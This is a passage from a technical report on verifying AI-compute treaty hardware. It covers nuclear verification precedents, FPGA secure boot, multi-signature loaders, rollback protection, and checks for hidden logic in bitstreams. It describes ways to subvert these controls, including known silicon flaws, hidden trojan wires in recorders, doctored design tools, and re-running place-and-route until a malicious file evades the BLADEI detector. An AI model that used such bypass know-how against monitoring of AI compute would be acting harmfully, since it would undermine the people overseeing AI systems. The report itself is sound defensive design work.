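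The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on arms control verification equipment in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them on verifying warhead dismantlement. The partners designed hardware and software jointly, so neither had to accept finished equipment from the other. The UK government says the inspecting and host parties must both approve the equipment as matching an agreed specification and able to perform only the agreed tasks. Under that requirement, a modified version would need both approvals again, so neither partner could change the equipment alone.

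*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the project's two prototypes. The first detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a weapon, and the second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The second used a simple modern microcontroller, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams, so anyone can examine a proposed change to the design. But publication does not prove that the device used in an inspection matches the design. To check, the inspecting side may want to take the device apart after the measurement, when the host has most reason to refuse. Kütt and Glaser conclude that in thirty years of research no information barrier has satisfied both sides at once.

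Another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, has the host provide the hardware that handles secret data and the inspecting side provide the firmware that runs on it. Each side also provides its own unit for receiving the non-secret result. This division closely resembles the one between an FPGA and its bitstream. With an FPGA, the inspecting side would write each new bitstream, and the host would have to certify it before letting it process the secret data. The inspecting side would still have to confirm that the host's chip ran the bitstream faithfully.

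Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. They argue that such a limited machine has very little room for a hidden program. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the processor to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since mapped every transistor in the chip.

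The machine compares an object's radiation with a template recorded from a trusted warhead. It sorts the detected gamma rays into twelve energy bands. For each band, it squares the difference between the measured and template counts, then divides by the template count. It adds up the twelve results, and the object passes if the total is below an agreed threshold. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a matching test source and 150 of a slightly different one, and the totals clearly distinguished the two. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

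Even simple hardware needs a rule on changes. The threshold is a single number in a short program, and a host that could secretly raise it might pass off a fake warhead as a real one. Kütt and Glaser are considering storing the program on punched cards to make it more transparent. Because factories still make the 6502, they also need a way to confirm that a processor is old, and they suggest checking the age of the parts or examining them with X-rays.

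An AI data centre needs far more speed than the Apple's processor, which runs at about a million clock cycles a second. A 100-gigabit link carries 12,500 bytes in each of those cycles. An old processor might still handle rare tasks, such as checking the signatures on an update. But even if it needed only 100 cycles to hash each byte, it would take about three and a half hours to hash a bitstream of a billion bits. An SRAM-based FPGA would have to repeat that check after every power cut.

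### What carries over to FPGAs

Much of the procedure could apply directly to FPGAs. The parties could treat any device that one side has held alone as that side's equipment, use common seals, send reviewers from a country that did not write the update, and repeat the review after every change. Part of this is easier with an FPGA than at a test-ban station, where an upgrade often brings in new hardware. After loading a new bitstream, the parties would not need to examine the chip again as long as they trusted the seals.

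The number of devices is a bigger obstacle. Cankaya's estimate of about 150 FPGAs covers only the outside links of one large data centre. Examining each for eight hours, as under New START, would take 1,200 hours for a single site. For updates, the parties could avoid this by making the functional comparison once for each version and an exact comparison on each device. That would work only if every device correctly reported the bitstream it was running, which a doctored device would not do.

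The speed of approval is a harder problem. The IAEA can take years to authorize equipment, and the J-MOX committee normally meets twice a year, whereas the FlexHEG researchers suggest that early versions of their software might expire after a month. No nuclear case described here shows mutually distrusting states jointly reviewing and approving new device logic on anything close to a monthly schedule.

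The logic is also far more complex. People can read a 4,000-byte program line by line, but nobody can do that with a billion-bit bitstream in a mostly proprietary format. Kütt and Glaser met this problem in an earlier barrier they built in 2015, which used a board with an FPGA. The FPGA modules were open source, but the bitstream was proprietary.

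## How does the chip check a new bitstream, and can it demand several states' signatures?

Nuclear inspectors control changes to their equipment with seals, visits and committees. An FPGA can enforce some of this control itself, because most current models can reject any bitstream that lacks a valid signature. Manufacturers designed this feature for companies protecting their own products, so it normally accepts only one owner's signature. States that want to share control would have to add a second check that counts their signatures.

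### The built-in check

The owner first makes a pair of keys and burns a hash of the public key into the chip's fuses, which can be written only once. On AMD's Versal chips, which combine processors with an FPGA, burning even part of this hash forces the chip to authenticate what it loads, according to AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021). In the devices covered by Altera's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025), a key in the fuses likewise identifies the owner and permanently turns on authentication.

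AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026) describes what a Versal chip does at each start. Fixed circuits put the test ports into a known secure state and clear the registers in the control section. They then hash the boot ROM, a program built permanently into the chip, and compare the result with a stored reference. If the two differ, the chip by default records the error and continues booting, but the owner can burn fuses that make it stop and lock down instead. The parties to a treaty would want the stricter setting. Next, the boot ROM clears its working memory. It also monitors temperature and voltage and tests the cryptographic circuits on problems with known answers, if the owner has chosen these options.

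The signature check uses two levels of key. The owner's primary key signs a secondary key, which signs the files, so the primary private key can stay locked away most of the time. The boot ROM hashes the primary public key that comes with the file and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. If they match, it uses the primary key to check the secondary key, and the secondary key to check the file. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* describes the same use of the secondary key in an earlier family. On a Versal chip, the first file to pass is a small management program, which then checks the rest of the image.

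If the owner encrypted the file, the chip decrypts it next. Frost's *Security*, a brief on Altera's Agilex 5 chips, explains that the design software encrypts a bitstream before signing it, so the chip can reject a bad file without decrypting it. UltraScale chips hold the decryption key in fuses or in battery-backed memory, and AMD says nobody can read it back from either. Encryption would matter less in a treaty device, because all the approvers need to see the file before they sign it.

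AMD also offers a mode that relies on encryption alone, in which the chip accepts any file that decrypts correctly under a secret key. This mode would suit a treaty poorly because everyone able to prepare a valid file would hold the same key, so a valid file would not reveal which state had prepared it.

Altera gives these jobs to the Secure Device Manager, a security processor inside the chip. According to Frost, the manager has three copies of its processor running in step, plus sensors for the clock, voltage and temperature. If the readings suggest tampering, it can lock the chip or erase the configuration and keys. The manager runs firmware that Altera writes and signs, and Altera's design software includes this firmware in each bitstream. Any rule that the states add therefore still depends on Altera's firmware.

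Microchip's flash FPGAs keep their configuration without power, so the important check happens when someone programs them. Microchip sells a system for programming them in factories that the designer does not trust. An engineer prepares the programming job from the owner's design, and a contract manufacturer runs it while the design and keys stay confidential. This system also assumes that the design has one owner.

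### Debug ports and cancelled keys

An open test or debug port on a chip could let someone bypass the signature check. The NSA guide to military FPGAs recommends disabling the test pins as one defence against an adversary who swaps the configuration file. It also recommends authenticating the file at every load, blocking attempts to read it back and requiring authentication for any modification.

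Intel's *Device Security* lists settings that disable JTAG, the main debug port, on Agilex 7 chips. It also explains that an owner can instead give another party limited access by authorizing a signed debug design, and can later withdraw it by cancelling a key number. For a treaty device, permanently closing the port looks safer, because anyone with debug permission might be able to bypass the approvers. The parties would have to finish loading the keys before closing the port, since some chips accept a key only through it.

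An owner needs a way to revoke a leaked key. A Versal chip has three slots for primary keys, and AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) says the owner can revoke two of them. Revoking the third leaves the chip unable to start. For secondary keys, the fuses hold 256 numbers and allow up to 255 revocations.

Intel's rule for Agilex chips is stricter. An owner can cancel a root key only while another one remains valid, and Intel (2022) requires a certificate signed with the key being canceled. This works if a thief has copied the key, but not if the owner has lost it. If each state held its own root key, the others could not use this procedure to remove a state without that state's help.

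### Can several owners share one chip?

In the file format described in AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2*, each image selects one of three primary key slots, and the chip checks the image against that key alone. If states A, B and C each had a slot, any of them could load a bitstream without asking the others.

Altera's chips come closer, because one owner of an Agilex chip can control the main design while a second controls a region that can change separately. According to Intel (2022), the second owner has a separate root key and signs the files for that region. The first owner must authorize this key before the chip will store it. Two organisations can therefore share the chip, but each signs its own part, and neither has to approve what the other loads.

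There is one real two-signature rule, and it applies only to firmware. Intel's *AN 933* explains that the owner of a Stratix 10 chip can make it check both Intel's signature and the owner's before it runs new firmware for the security processor. For Agilex, Intel's *Co-Signing SDM Firmware* describes how the owner signs Intel's firmware package and puts the result into the bitstream. The rule would not let two states jointly approve a recorder's circuit, because it doesn't cover the circuit and the manufacturer is always one of the two signers.

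Recent research has concentrated on how several companies can share a pool of chips. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment*, observe that existing secure boot mainly protects individual devices. Their scheme lets several design companies send protected bitstreams to chips from several manufacturers in a shared data centre. It controls which chips may receive a file, but each company still acts alone when it sends one.

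The public documents from AMD, Altera and Microchip do not describe any FPGA that requires k of n owners to sign the same bitstream. A confidential manual might, since AMD and Altera release their detailed security guides only under non-disclosure agreements. But a secret feature would be of limited use here, because every party must be able to examine the check it relies on. States could still require joint approval within the existing single slot by using a threshold signature, which the chip verifies as if it were one owner's signature.

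### What has gone wrong

In 2020, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar disclosed Starbleed, a flaw in Xilinx's 7-series and Virtex-6 FPGAs that lets an attacker read an encrypted bitstream and alter it without the chip detecting the change. The flaw is in the silicon, so no update can repair it, and owners can only restrict access to the chip or replace it. Starbleed does not affect the later UltraScale families, which protect their bitstreams differently.

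In 2022, AMD disclosed an authentication flaw in the Zynq-7000 that let someone with physical access to the device bypass the signature check and load their own image. The flaw was in the first-stage loader, which owners can replace, so AMD was able to fix it in software. But an attacker could reinstall the old loader if its signature is still valid, so the owner may also have to revoke the key that signed it.

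Ender and other researchers later found that an attacker could bypass RSA authentication on UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs. This flaw is also in the silicon, but owners can protect the chips by choosing the right security settings.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a hidden way into the ProASIC3, a flash FPGA, that defeated its protection against reading and reprogramming. They called it a backdoor. Microsemi, which then made the chip, denied designing any feature to bypass the user's security. It said the chip had an internal test facility that was disabled in shipped devices. Whether or not the function was meant as a backdoor, an update could not have removed it, because it was built into the silicon.

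An owner can also leave a chip exposed by not using its security features. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warns that an adversary could take over unused authentication functions, run their own code and lock the customer out. In a treaty device, the parties would have to fill or disable every key slot before the host had sole access to the device.

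Among other changes in current families, a Versal chip checks its own boot ROM, and AMD has begun to prepare for attacks by quantum computers. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025) lists only the common RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, but the second generation of Versal adds LMS, a signature type that relies only on hashing and should resist such attacks. The three smallest Spartan UltraScale+ chips accept only LMS, according to AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header* (2026).

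None of this rules out another flaw in the silicon. Xilinx had been selling 7-series chips for roughly nine years when Starbleed became public, and a treaty device might stay in place as long. The parties would need spare devices with a different chip, or a second check independent of the first.

### A loader that counts signatures

The parties can use the built-in check to admit a single program, the joint loader. The chip verifies the loader at every start, and the loader verifies everything else. Some companies already layer their software this way. wolfSSL, which develops a loader called wolfBoot, recommends such a design for the Zynq UltraScale+. AMD's boot ROM checks a small first stage, which starts wolfBoot, and wolfBoot applies its own signature check and update rules before it accepts any other software or bitstream. wolfSSL advises keeping the first stage small, unchanging and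 easy to review, and leaving decisions about updates to wolfBoot.

On a Versal chip, the parties could set this up in one joint session. They would examine the loader's code, build it together and sign it. They would burn the hash of the primary public key into one slot, revoke the other two and destroy the private keys. The chip would still start normally, because it needs only the public keys to check the loader. Nobody could sign another loader unless a copy of the private keys survived, and the parties might find it hard to prove to each other that none had.

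On an Altera chip, the states would also have to deal with the vendor's firmware. If they turned on co-signing and then destroyed the owner's key, Altera's signature alone would no longer be enough to install new firmware, but they would also lose any later security fixes from Altera.

Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for counting approvals. The loader already holds the approvers' public keys and the required number of approvals, k. It receives the file and a list of signatures, each with its signer's name. It hashes the file, starts with an empty set of approvers, and takes the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer whose public key it does not hold or who is already in the set. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the file's hash and adds the signer to the set if the check passes. The loader accepts the file as soon as the set has k members, and rejects it if the signatures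 run out first.

Suppose the loader receives six signatures in the example with approvers A, B, C and I and a threshold of three. One comes from D, a state that is not an approver, and C signed an earlier draft by mistake.

| Signature | What the loader does | Approvers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Check passes, adds A | 1 |
| D | Skips it, because D is not on the list | 1 |
| B | Check passes, adds B | 2 |
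| A again | Skips it, because A already counts | 2 |
| C, for an earlier draft | Check fails, because the hash is different | 2 |
| I | Check passes, adds I and accepts the file | 3 |

Without the last signature, the loader would refuse the file. A loader that mistakenly counted valid signatures instead of distinct signers would have accepted it at the fourth line, with only two approvers. The loader adds a signer only after the signature passes the check, so nobody can block A by first sending a damaged signature in A's name.

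The algorithm identifies signers by name, so it would count one public key twice if the list contained it under two names. The parties have to make sure that the keys are all different and that a different approver controls each one. The algorithm also stops once it has enough signatures, so if the first three are enough, the loader never checks the fourth. A treaty device should probably check and store every signature, so that the parties can later see everyone who approved the change.

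### What the approvers have to sign

In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the signatures cover only the hash of the file. That shows which circuit the approvers accepted, but not where, when or under what conditions they meant it to run. The usual solution is a manifest, a short document that describes the update and contains the file's hash. The approvers sign the manifest. An internet standard called SUIT already defines such a document for small connected devices, and Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, explain that devices use it to authenticate an update, confirm its authorization and validate the new image. For a treaty device, the manifest would need at least the following:

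- The class of device, and sometimes the individual device. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), in *ASSURED*, point out that a manufacturer may sign updates for several models with one key, or turn on debugging only in development units. If the manifest did not name the device, the host could load a debugging version meant for a test laboratory into a working recorder.
- The version number, so that the loader can recognise an older file.
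- An expiry date, after which the loader stops accepting the file. The host controls the power, so the device would need its own protected clock, with a battery.
- The settings that go with the circuit, such as the number of packets per hash. If these came in a separate unsigned file, the host or the inspecting side could change what the recorder reveals without touching the circuit.
- Any new list of approvers and any new value of k. The loader must judge this change by the old list and the old threshold, or the newcomers could vote themselves in.

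If small changes need fewer signatures than large ones, the loader must determine the kind of change itself. If it relied on a label in the manifest, a minority could load a whole new circuit by labeling it as a change to one setting.

AMD's *Bitstream Authentication Using External Memory* (2025) notes that the bitstream for a Zynq UltraScale+ is too large to fit inside the chip, so the chip must use external memory that an adversary may be able to reach. A loader that checked the file there and then read it again to install it might install a different file from the one it checked.

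The manifest can solve this by listing a hash for each small piece of the file. A bitstream of a billion bits is 125 megabytes, so one-megabyte pieces would need 125 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 4,000 bytes in all, which easily fits inside the chip. The loader first checks the approvers' signatures on the manifest. It then brings in one piece at a time, hashes it inside the chip and installs it only if the hash matches. The new circuit must stay inactive until the last piece has passed, and the loader must erase everything if any piece fails. Versal chips already have a similar option, which uses one authenticated table of hashes for the parts of an image.

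### Keeping old versions out

Suppose version 7 of the recorder has a flaw that lets some traffic pass unrecorded, and the approvers sign version 8 to fix it. The host still has the version 7 file, and the three signatures on it are still valid. To stop the host from reinstalling it, the loader keeps a counter that can only go up and refuses any file whose version number is lower than the counter. Once version 8 has started successfully, the counter moves to 8 and the loader refuses version 7. If version 8 turns out to be worse, the approvers can sign the old circuit again as version 9.

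The counter has to be inside the chip. If it were in ordinary memory on the circuit board, the host could copy that memory before the update and restore it afterwards. Fuses are a natural place to store the counter because they change in only one direction, but each chip has a limited number. On a Versal chip, the owner could get a similar effect by signing each version with a new secondary key and revoking the previous one. The chip allows 255 revocations, enough for about 21 years of monthly updates but less than five years of weekly ones.

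If the loader advances the counter before the new circuit has been shown to work, a faulty update could leave the device with nothing it is allowed to run. Many loaders keep two copies of the software for this reason. wolfSSL's *Secure Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* describes a loader that returns to the other copy if the new one is invalid and uses a version check to prevent a downgrade. A treaty loader could keep the old bitstream until the new one has passed a self-test, and only then advance the counter.

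A counter can stop the host from returning to an older version, but it cannot make the host install a newer one. Operators often leave old software in place even when they have nothing to hide. Tacchella and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.06 million devices on the public internet, whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Petrie and Aarne would make the device stop unless it regularly receives a licence stating the lowest version allowed to run. The licence could arrive by any route, including by hand, so the device would not need an internet connection.

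### One chip or two?

If the loader runs inside the FPGA, the file does not have to cross the circuit board between the check and the installation, so an attacker would have to open the chip or disturb its operation to interfere. The drawback is that a single manufacturer supplies the boot ROM, the fuses and the checking circuit. Altera's three lockstep processors do not remove this dependence, because they protect against faults and all come from Altera.

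A separate security chip could be simpler, easier to inspect and made in another country. Intel's *Security User Guide* (2020) describes an accelerator card on which a small secondary chip authenticates the images for the main FPGA as well as its own. Each image has its own chain of keys, and the chip refuses files signed directly with a root key. But the approved file then travels over wires to the FPGA, and a host with access to those wires could send a different file. The FPGA would therefore still need its own check, or both chips would have to sit inside one sealed enclosure.

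The parties could also use two chips, one chosen by the host and one by the inspecting side, and install a bitstream only if both accept it. This resembles Simmons's seismic station with a signing unit from each side. If each chip independently had a 1 percent chance of hidden sabotage, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.01 percent. However, two chips would be less reliable than one. If each also had a 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good update, the pair would reject about 2 percent of good updates, and either side could block an update by building a chip that rejects it.

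Petrie and Aarne suggest using processors from several manufacturers, with a two-thirds vote if there are three. As with Trimberger's three copies of a circuit, this would cut a 1 percent risk of either a bad approval or a wrong refusal to about 0.03 percent. They caution that each added processor may give a saboteur another way to disrupt the AI chips. The circuit that counts the votes would be a weak point here too. For two states that mostly fear hidden sabotage, the pair looks stronger, as long as they can accept more failed updates.

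### Systems that already count signatures

Software developers have used shared approval for years, so counting signatures is a well-tested method. The best-known system is The Update Framework, a general design for protecting software repositories. Asokan and colleagues describe how it divides authority among four roles, each of which can require a minimum number of signatures from its own set of keys. The root role signs the other roles' public keys, and its own private keys should stay offline. The targets role signs the descriptions of the software. The snapshot role confirms which version of each description is current. The timestamp role regularly signs a new statement, even when nothing has changed, so that a device can detect when someone is withholding news of an update.

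A treaty could copy this division. The approvers would fill the targets role when they signed a bitstream and the root role when they changed the list of keys, perhaps with a higher threshold for key changes. The inspectorate could sign the routine timestamps without being able to change the circuit.

Uptane, a version of the framework for cars, adds a second repository that decides which software each vehicle should install. The vehicle reports what its components are running, and the repository replies with a list of the correct software for each component, identified by serial number. A treaty body with thousands of recorders would have a similar task. Asokan and colleagues note that neither system checks whether a device has installed the update properly, which treaty parties would certainly want to know.

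These systems mostly deal with ordinary software, but Georgia Tech's *Multi-Party Remote Update for Hardware/Software Systems* (2018) describes a project closer to the treaty case. The project proposes that several parties update both a device's software and its reconfigurable hardware through a hardware root of trust, which holds the keys and does all the cryptographic work, isolated from attacks through either the software or the reconfigurable logic. Its later publications include an open-source design for multi-party updates to data acquisition devices, which are roughly equivalent to treaty recorders.

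The most direct evidence is a working prototype on a much smaller chip. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents an open-source loader that accepts an update only if several maintainers have signed it. The loader runs on an ordinary microcontroller with little memory and needs no special security hardware. It reads updates from a memory card, as a treaty device without a network connection could. The maintainers freeze the software, build it so that everyone gets the same result, sign it separately and combine the signatures, without sharing private keys.

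Tolkachev's prototype shows that k-of-n approval does not require a large or expensive chip, but not that the method works between rivals. When a listener asked what would stop approved firmware from overwriting the loader and its keys, Tolkachev replied that nothing fully could on this microcontroller. The design relied on every key holder wanting to keep the product secure.

### Who can replace the loader?

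The same danger exists on an FPGA. A bitstream that could write to the loader's memory or the list of approvers would need three signatures only once, and then whoever wrote it could load anything. Many FPGAs also let the running circuit change parts of its own configuration. The loader therefore has to lock its memory, the fuses and the configuration port before it starts a new circuit, and the hardware has to prevent the circuit from unlocking them. Tolkachev recommends chips with this hardware separation.

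The parties must also decide who, if anyone, may deliberately replace the loader. If they destroyed the keys used to approve it, they could not change it, and a serious flaw would force them to replace every device. If three signatures were enough, as for other updates, those three parties could install a loader that needed no signatures from anyone else or ignored the version counter. The three-of-four rule would then protect the fourth party only for as long as the other three chose to keep it. Requiring all four signatures for a new loader would prevent this, but any party could then block an urgent repair.

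The parties could reduce the problem by putting as little as possible in the permanent part. The first stage might contain only a signature check and the rule that all four must approve a new loader. The loader above it could handle file formats, expiry dates and the ordinary three-of-four count, which are more likely to need correction.

This arrangement can be no more secure than the chip's built-in signature check. If that check uses RSA and a quantum computer breaks RSA, an attacker could forge the signature on a new first stage and replace everything above it, however many states had to sign the bitstream. Destroying the original private key would not help, because the attacker could compute it from the public key. This is a good reason to choose a chip whose built-in check accepts hash-based signatures, even if its other features are less convenient.

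## How can a state know what a bitstream does before signing it?

A loader that counts signatures will install a bitstream with a hidden function if three approvers sign it. Nobody can read a bitstream directly, so an approver has to either check the steps that produced it from a readable design or reconstruct the circuit from the file.

### Where hidden logic can enter

An attacker could add hidden logic at any step from the agreed specification to the finished bitstream, including writing the source code, synthesis (which produces the netlist), and place and route.

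A gap in the specification may be enough to let the host cheat. For example, if the specification does not mention malformed packets, a circuit that ignores them would comply, and the host could send secret traffic in packets that look malformed. The NSA's guide to military FPGAs bans any function that does not trace back to a written requirement.

An insider could write a hidden function into the source code or bring one in with a ready-made block from another company. The NSA accepts such blocks only if their code is readable. The insider could also weaken the tests so they never reach the hidden function, which can be very small. According to *Trojan-Resilient NTT*, attackers mostly prefer to corrupt control signals, because this takes few resources and one bad signal can disrupt a whole computation. In a recorder, a single wire that switched off the hashing circuit for certain packets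 would be enough.

A doctored synthesis or place-and-route program could add logic that appears in no source file. The program that writes the bitstream could also change settings outside the circuit, such as those for the debug port or key storage. Someone could also swap the finished file between the checks and the signing.

Checking a design program against the hash its vendor signed will catch tampering on the way to the customer, but not tampering by an insider during development, because the vendor will have signed the altered version. The NSA considers it impractical for a single project to inspect a vendor's whole design suite, so it recommends checking what the suite produces.

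### Building the same file separately

The simplest such check is a reproducible build, in which each approver compiles the same source on its own computers and hashes the result. If A, B, C and I all get the same hash as the file they are about to sign, none of them has altered it during or after compilation.

The NSA wants the second team to obtain its software separately and have a different administrator install it, because an attacker may know how the first team gets its software. Both teams use the same source, scripts, settings and software versions. They then compare their unencrypted files, which must match except for header information such as timestamps. If the files differ elsewhere, the teams can compare intermediate results to find the step where the difference arose. Treaty parties would have to set the timestamp in advance for their hashes to match.

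Two honest builds of the same design can produce different bitstreams. Placement programs can't try every way to place a circuit on a chip, so they often start from a random arrangement and improve it by moving elements around. A different starting arrangement usually leads to a different final one, which does the same job but has a different bitstream. The approvers can prevent this by fixing the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. They also have to fix the version of every tool and avoid parallel processing whose result depends on which part finishes first.

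TKey, a USB security key built around a small Lattice FPGA, already uses these controls. *TKey hardware design* explains that the developers use only open tools and keep the bitstream's expected hash beside the source. *Board designs, FPGA verilog, firmware for TKey* lists exact tool versions and includes patches for how the placement program handles its seed. An automatic check that Lublin added in *Use tkey-builder:2; add hashes & checks for bitstream & fw bins* compares the hash of each newly built bitstream with the recorded one. In *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, Kourzanov and Anmol (2026) propose hashing the tools, environment and build instructions as well as the output. They have applied this to simulations and tests of an open processor, but not yet to place and route.

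Reproducible builds have one serious weakness, which is that they don't detect tampering with the build software itself. All the approvers run the same version of that software, so if someone doctored it at the vendor, every approver will get the same doctored file and the hashes will match.

Using two independently written programs would help, but they would normally place the circuit differently and produce different files. By the last step, however, every element and wire has its place, so two correct programs should write the same bitstream. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (Maló 2026) describes a new bitstream writer for two old chip families. In tests, its files matched the vendor's byte for byte when both programs started from the same placed and routed design. The match is good evidence that the vendor's writer did not add anything to those designs.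 The comparison would not reveal an addition that the vendor's writer makes to every file, because Maló worked out the format from that program's output.

### Closed and open tools

The vendors' design programs are mostly closed, so customers can run them but not read their code. The main open alternatives are Yosys for synthesis and nextpnr for place and route. They can produce a bitstream only for chips whose bitstream format someone has documented, often by experiment. The table combines Maló's chips with those that Debian's *nextpnr* and FreeBSD's *devel/nextpnr* list for versions 0.9 and 0.10.

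| Chip family | Maker | Open tools |
|---|---|---|
| iCE40, ECP5, Nexus | Lattice (US) | Supported |
| LittleBee | Gowin (China) | Supported |
| GateMate | Cologne Chip (Germany) | Supported |
| NG-Ultra | NanoXplore (France) | Supported except for the last step |
| MachXO2 | Lattice (US) | Experimental |
| Cyclone V | Altera (US) | Experimental |
| 7-series | AMD (US) | Experimental |
| Spartan-3E, Spartan-6 | AMD (US) | Six models, through Maló's tools |

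*On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) notes that GateMate's vendor recommends the open tools. For NG-Ultra, however, *nextpnr portable FPGA place and route tool* warns that only the vendor's program can write the final binary file. Open tools are also not automatically repeatable. One packager of nextpnr left out GateMate because its build was not reproducible.

The United States and China could therefore choose a European chip with open tools. But most of the chips these tools support are small or old, and the tools do not support Versal, UltraScale+ or Agilex, which are better suited to recording several 100-gigabit links. NLnet, a foundation that funds open-source projects, describes a plan to complete the open tools for AMD's 7-series, so that engineers can be sure the vendor's software has not added a backdoor. The plan includes fast network connections, with a 10-gigabit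 Ethernet switch as an example. However, the 7-series is one of the families with the Starbleed flaw.

For now, the parties could use open tools for a small, separate chip that checks signatures, but they would probably need closed tools for the recorder.

### Comparing the circuit with the source

Logical equivalence checking can catch a doctored tool even if every approver used it. It tests whether two descriptions of a circuit, such as the source and the netlist, always behave the same. The checker first pairs up the flip-flops in the two descriptions. The output of the logic between flip-flops depends only on its current inputs. For each pair, the checker feeds the outputs of the logic driving the two flip-flops into an exclusive-or gate, and a solver searches for an input that makes them differ. The solver either finds one, which shows where the designs disagree, or proves that none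 exists.

Ordinary testing cannot reveal everything a large circuit does. Suppose a hidden circuit stops the recorder when a packet contains one particular 64-bit number. Trying all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible numbers at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A solver can often find the number by analyzing the circuit's logic instead of trying every value.

The NSA recommends equivalence checking as far as possible, and says it is currently the only way to deal with a tool that someone tampered with at the vendor. It warns that synthesis rearranges the logic to save space or time, which makes it hard to match the logic before and after, so it advises checking after each step and giving the checker hints about which parts correspond. It also notes that the bitstream format is usually secret, so the checker cannot easily read the file that the approvers will sign.

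Even a perfect match shows only that the bitstream implements the source. If the source contains a hidden function, the bitstream will contain it too, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

### Working back from the bitstream

Someone has to recover a netlist from the bitstream to include it in the comparison. Researchers usually start by making many small designs with the vendor's software, changing one element at a time and noting which bits differ. Once they know what each bit controls, they can read the contents of the lookup tables and follow the switches to see how the tables connect.

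Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits, 23 of them about FPGAs. They found no peer-reviewed public tool that can recover an arbitrary netlist from a bitstream. The usable options are open-source projects such as IceStorm, for Lattice's iCE40, and Project X-Ray, for AMD's 7-series, and neither is complete. Several papers report perfect recovery, but only in tests on tiny circuits, in one case a three-bit adder. An unused component can also be impossible to distinguish from one left at its default setting.

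Progress on new chips is slow, partly because many methods, including Maló's, depend on ISE, a Xilinx program that has been obsolete since 2013. ISE lets researchers control each element separately, but AMD's current software does not. Documenting the Spartan-3E took about 7,000 runs of around a minute each, or five days of computing. After the main routing experiments, Maló knew the bits for 92 percent of the wiring switches examined. The new bitstream writer will not produce a file that uses a feature whose bits are unknown. Approvers could apply this rule in reverse and refuse to sign any file containing a bit that nobody can explain.

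Understanding a recovered netlist is a separate problem. Karadağ and colleagues report that no tool automates the whole process and that experts still have to interpret the results. This matters less to approvers, who have the source and only need to compare the netlist with it. They do need a complete description of the bitstream format, which AMD and Altera could supply if the parties made it a condition of buying the chips. The parties would still have to test that description against real bitstreams.

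States should not rely heavily on published success rates. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers. Most of the others had published no tools or data. Only 18 of the 187 could be tested, and 11 of those failed, mainly because evaluation material was missing.

### Could AI write the proof?

AI systems became much better at writing formal proofs in 2026. Such proofs would suit a treaty well because a small program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. B could therefore accept a proof from A's AI, as long as both states agreed on exactly what it had to prove.

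It is unclear whether these advances yet cover the whole path from an FPGA design's specification to its bitstream. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Maló's tools under Maló's direction, but the evidence that they work comes from file comparisons, simulations and runs on real chips. A proof about the source code alone would not cover the bitstream. Covering it would also require an accurate description of the bitstream format, so AI may help sooner by making formats easier to document.

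### Screening files with machine learning

A much faster method is to train a program to recognise suspicious bitstreams. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) presents BLADEI, a detector that needs neither the design's source nor knowledge of the bitstream format. It combines a neural network's analysis of a 4,096-byte segment of the file with statistics about the file, such as how often each byte value occurs. Screening takes about 16 seconds on a small board.

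BLADEI was trained and tested on 1,383 bitstreams, some harmless and some with malicious additions. They were made by placing and routing 23 designs from a public collection of test circuits in different ways. BLADEI achieved a macro F1 score of 0.91. F1 is 2pr/(p + r), where r is the share of malicious files that the detector catches and p is the share of its alarms that are correct. The macro score averages this figure with the equivalent figure for harmless files.

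In the test set, BLADEI caught 127 malicious files and missed seven, so r, the share of malicious files caught, was 95 percent. The test set contained a fifth of all the files, so about 143 of the files in it were harmless. BLADEI's macro F1 of 0.91 implies about 18 false alarms, or one for every eight harmless files. With monthly updates, the approvers would investigate a false alarm roughly every eight months, which they could probably tolerate.

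The missed files are a bigger problem, because a state can choose which file to submit. BLADEI's code is public, so a dishonest state could test its file before submitting it. If the detector flagged the file, the state could place and route the same circuit with a different seed and test it again. If each attempt had an independent 7 in 134 chance of passing, the state would need 19 attempts on average, and 56 attempts would give it a 95 percent chance of at least one pass. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but the state could also redesign the malicious circuit. Since the state would submit only a file that had passed, the other approvers would learn almost nothing from seeing it pass again.

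A state could also write a kind of malicious circuit not among the 23 designs. Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to fool the detector for future work. BLADEI may be useful as an extra alarm, but an approver should not sign a file just because it passes.

### A review before signing

The approvers would have to combine several of these checks. The NSA has rules for many of them, but it wrote those rules for a single organisation with security-cleared staff, not for rival states. Suppose again that the recorder misreads a new kind of packet, and that engineers in A write the repair.

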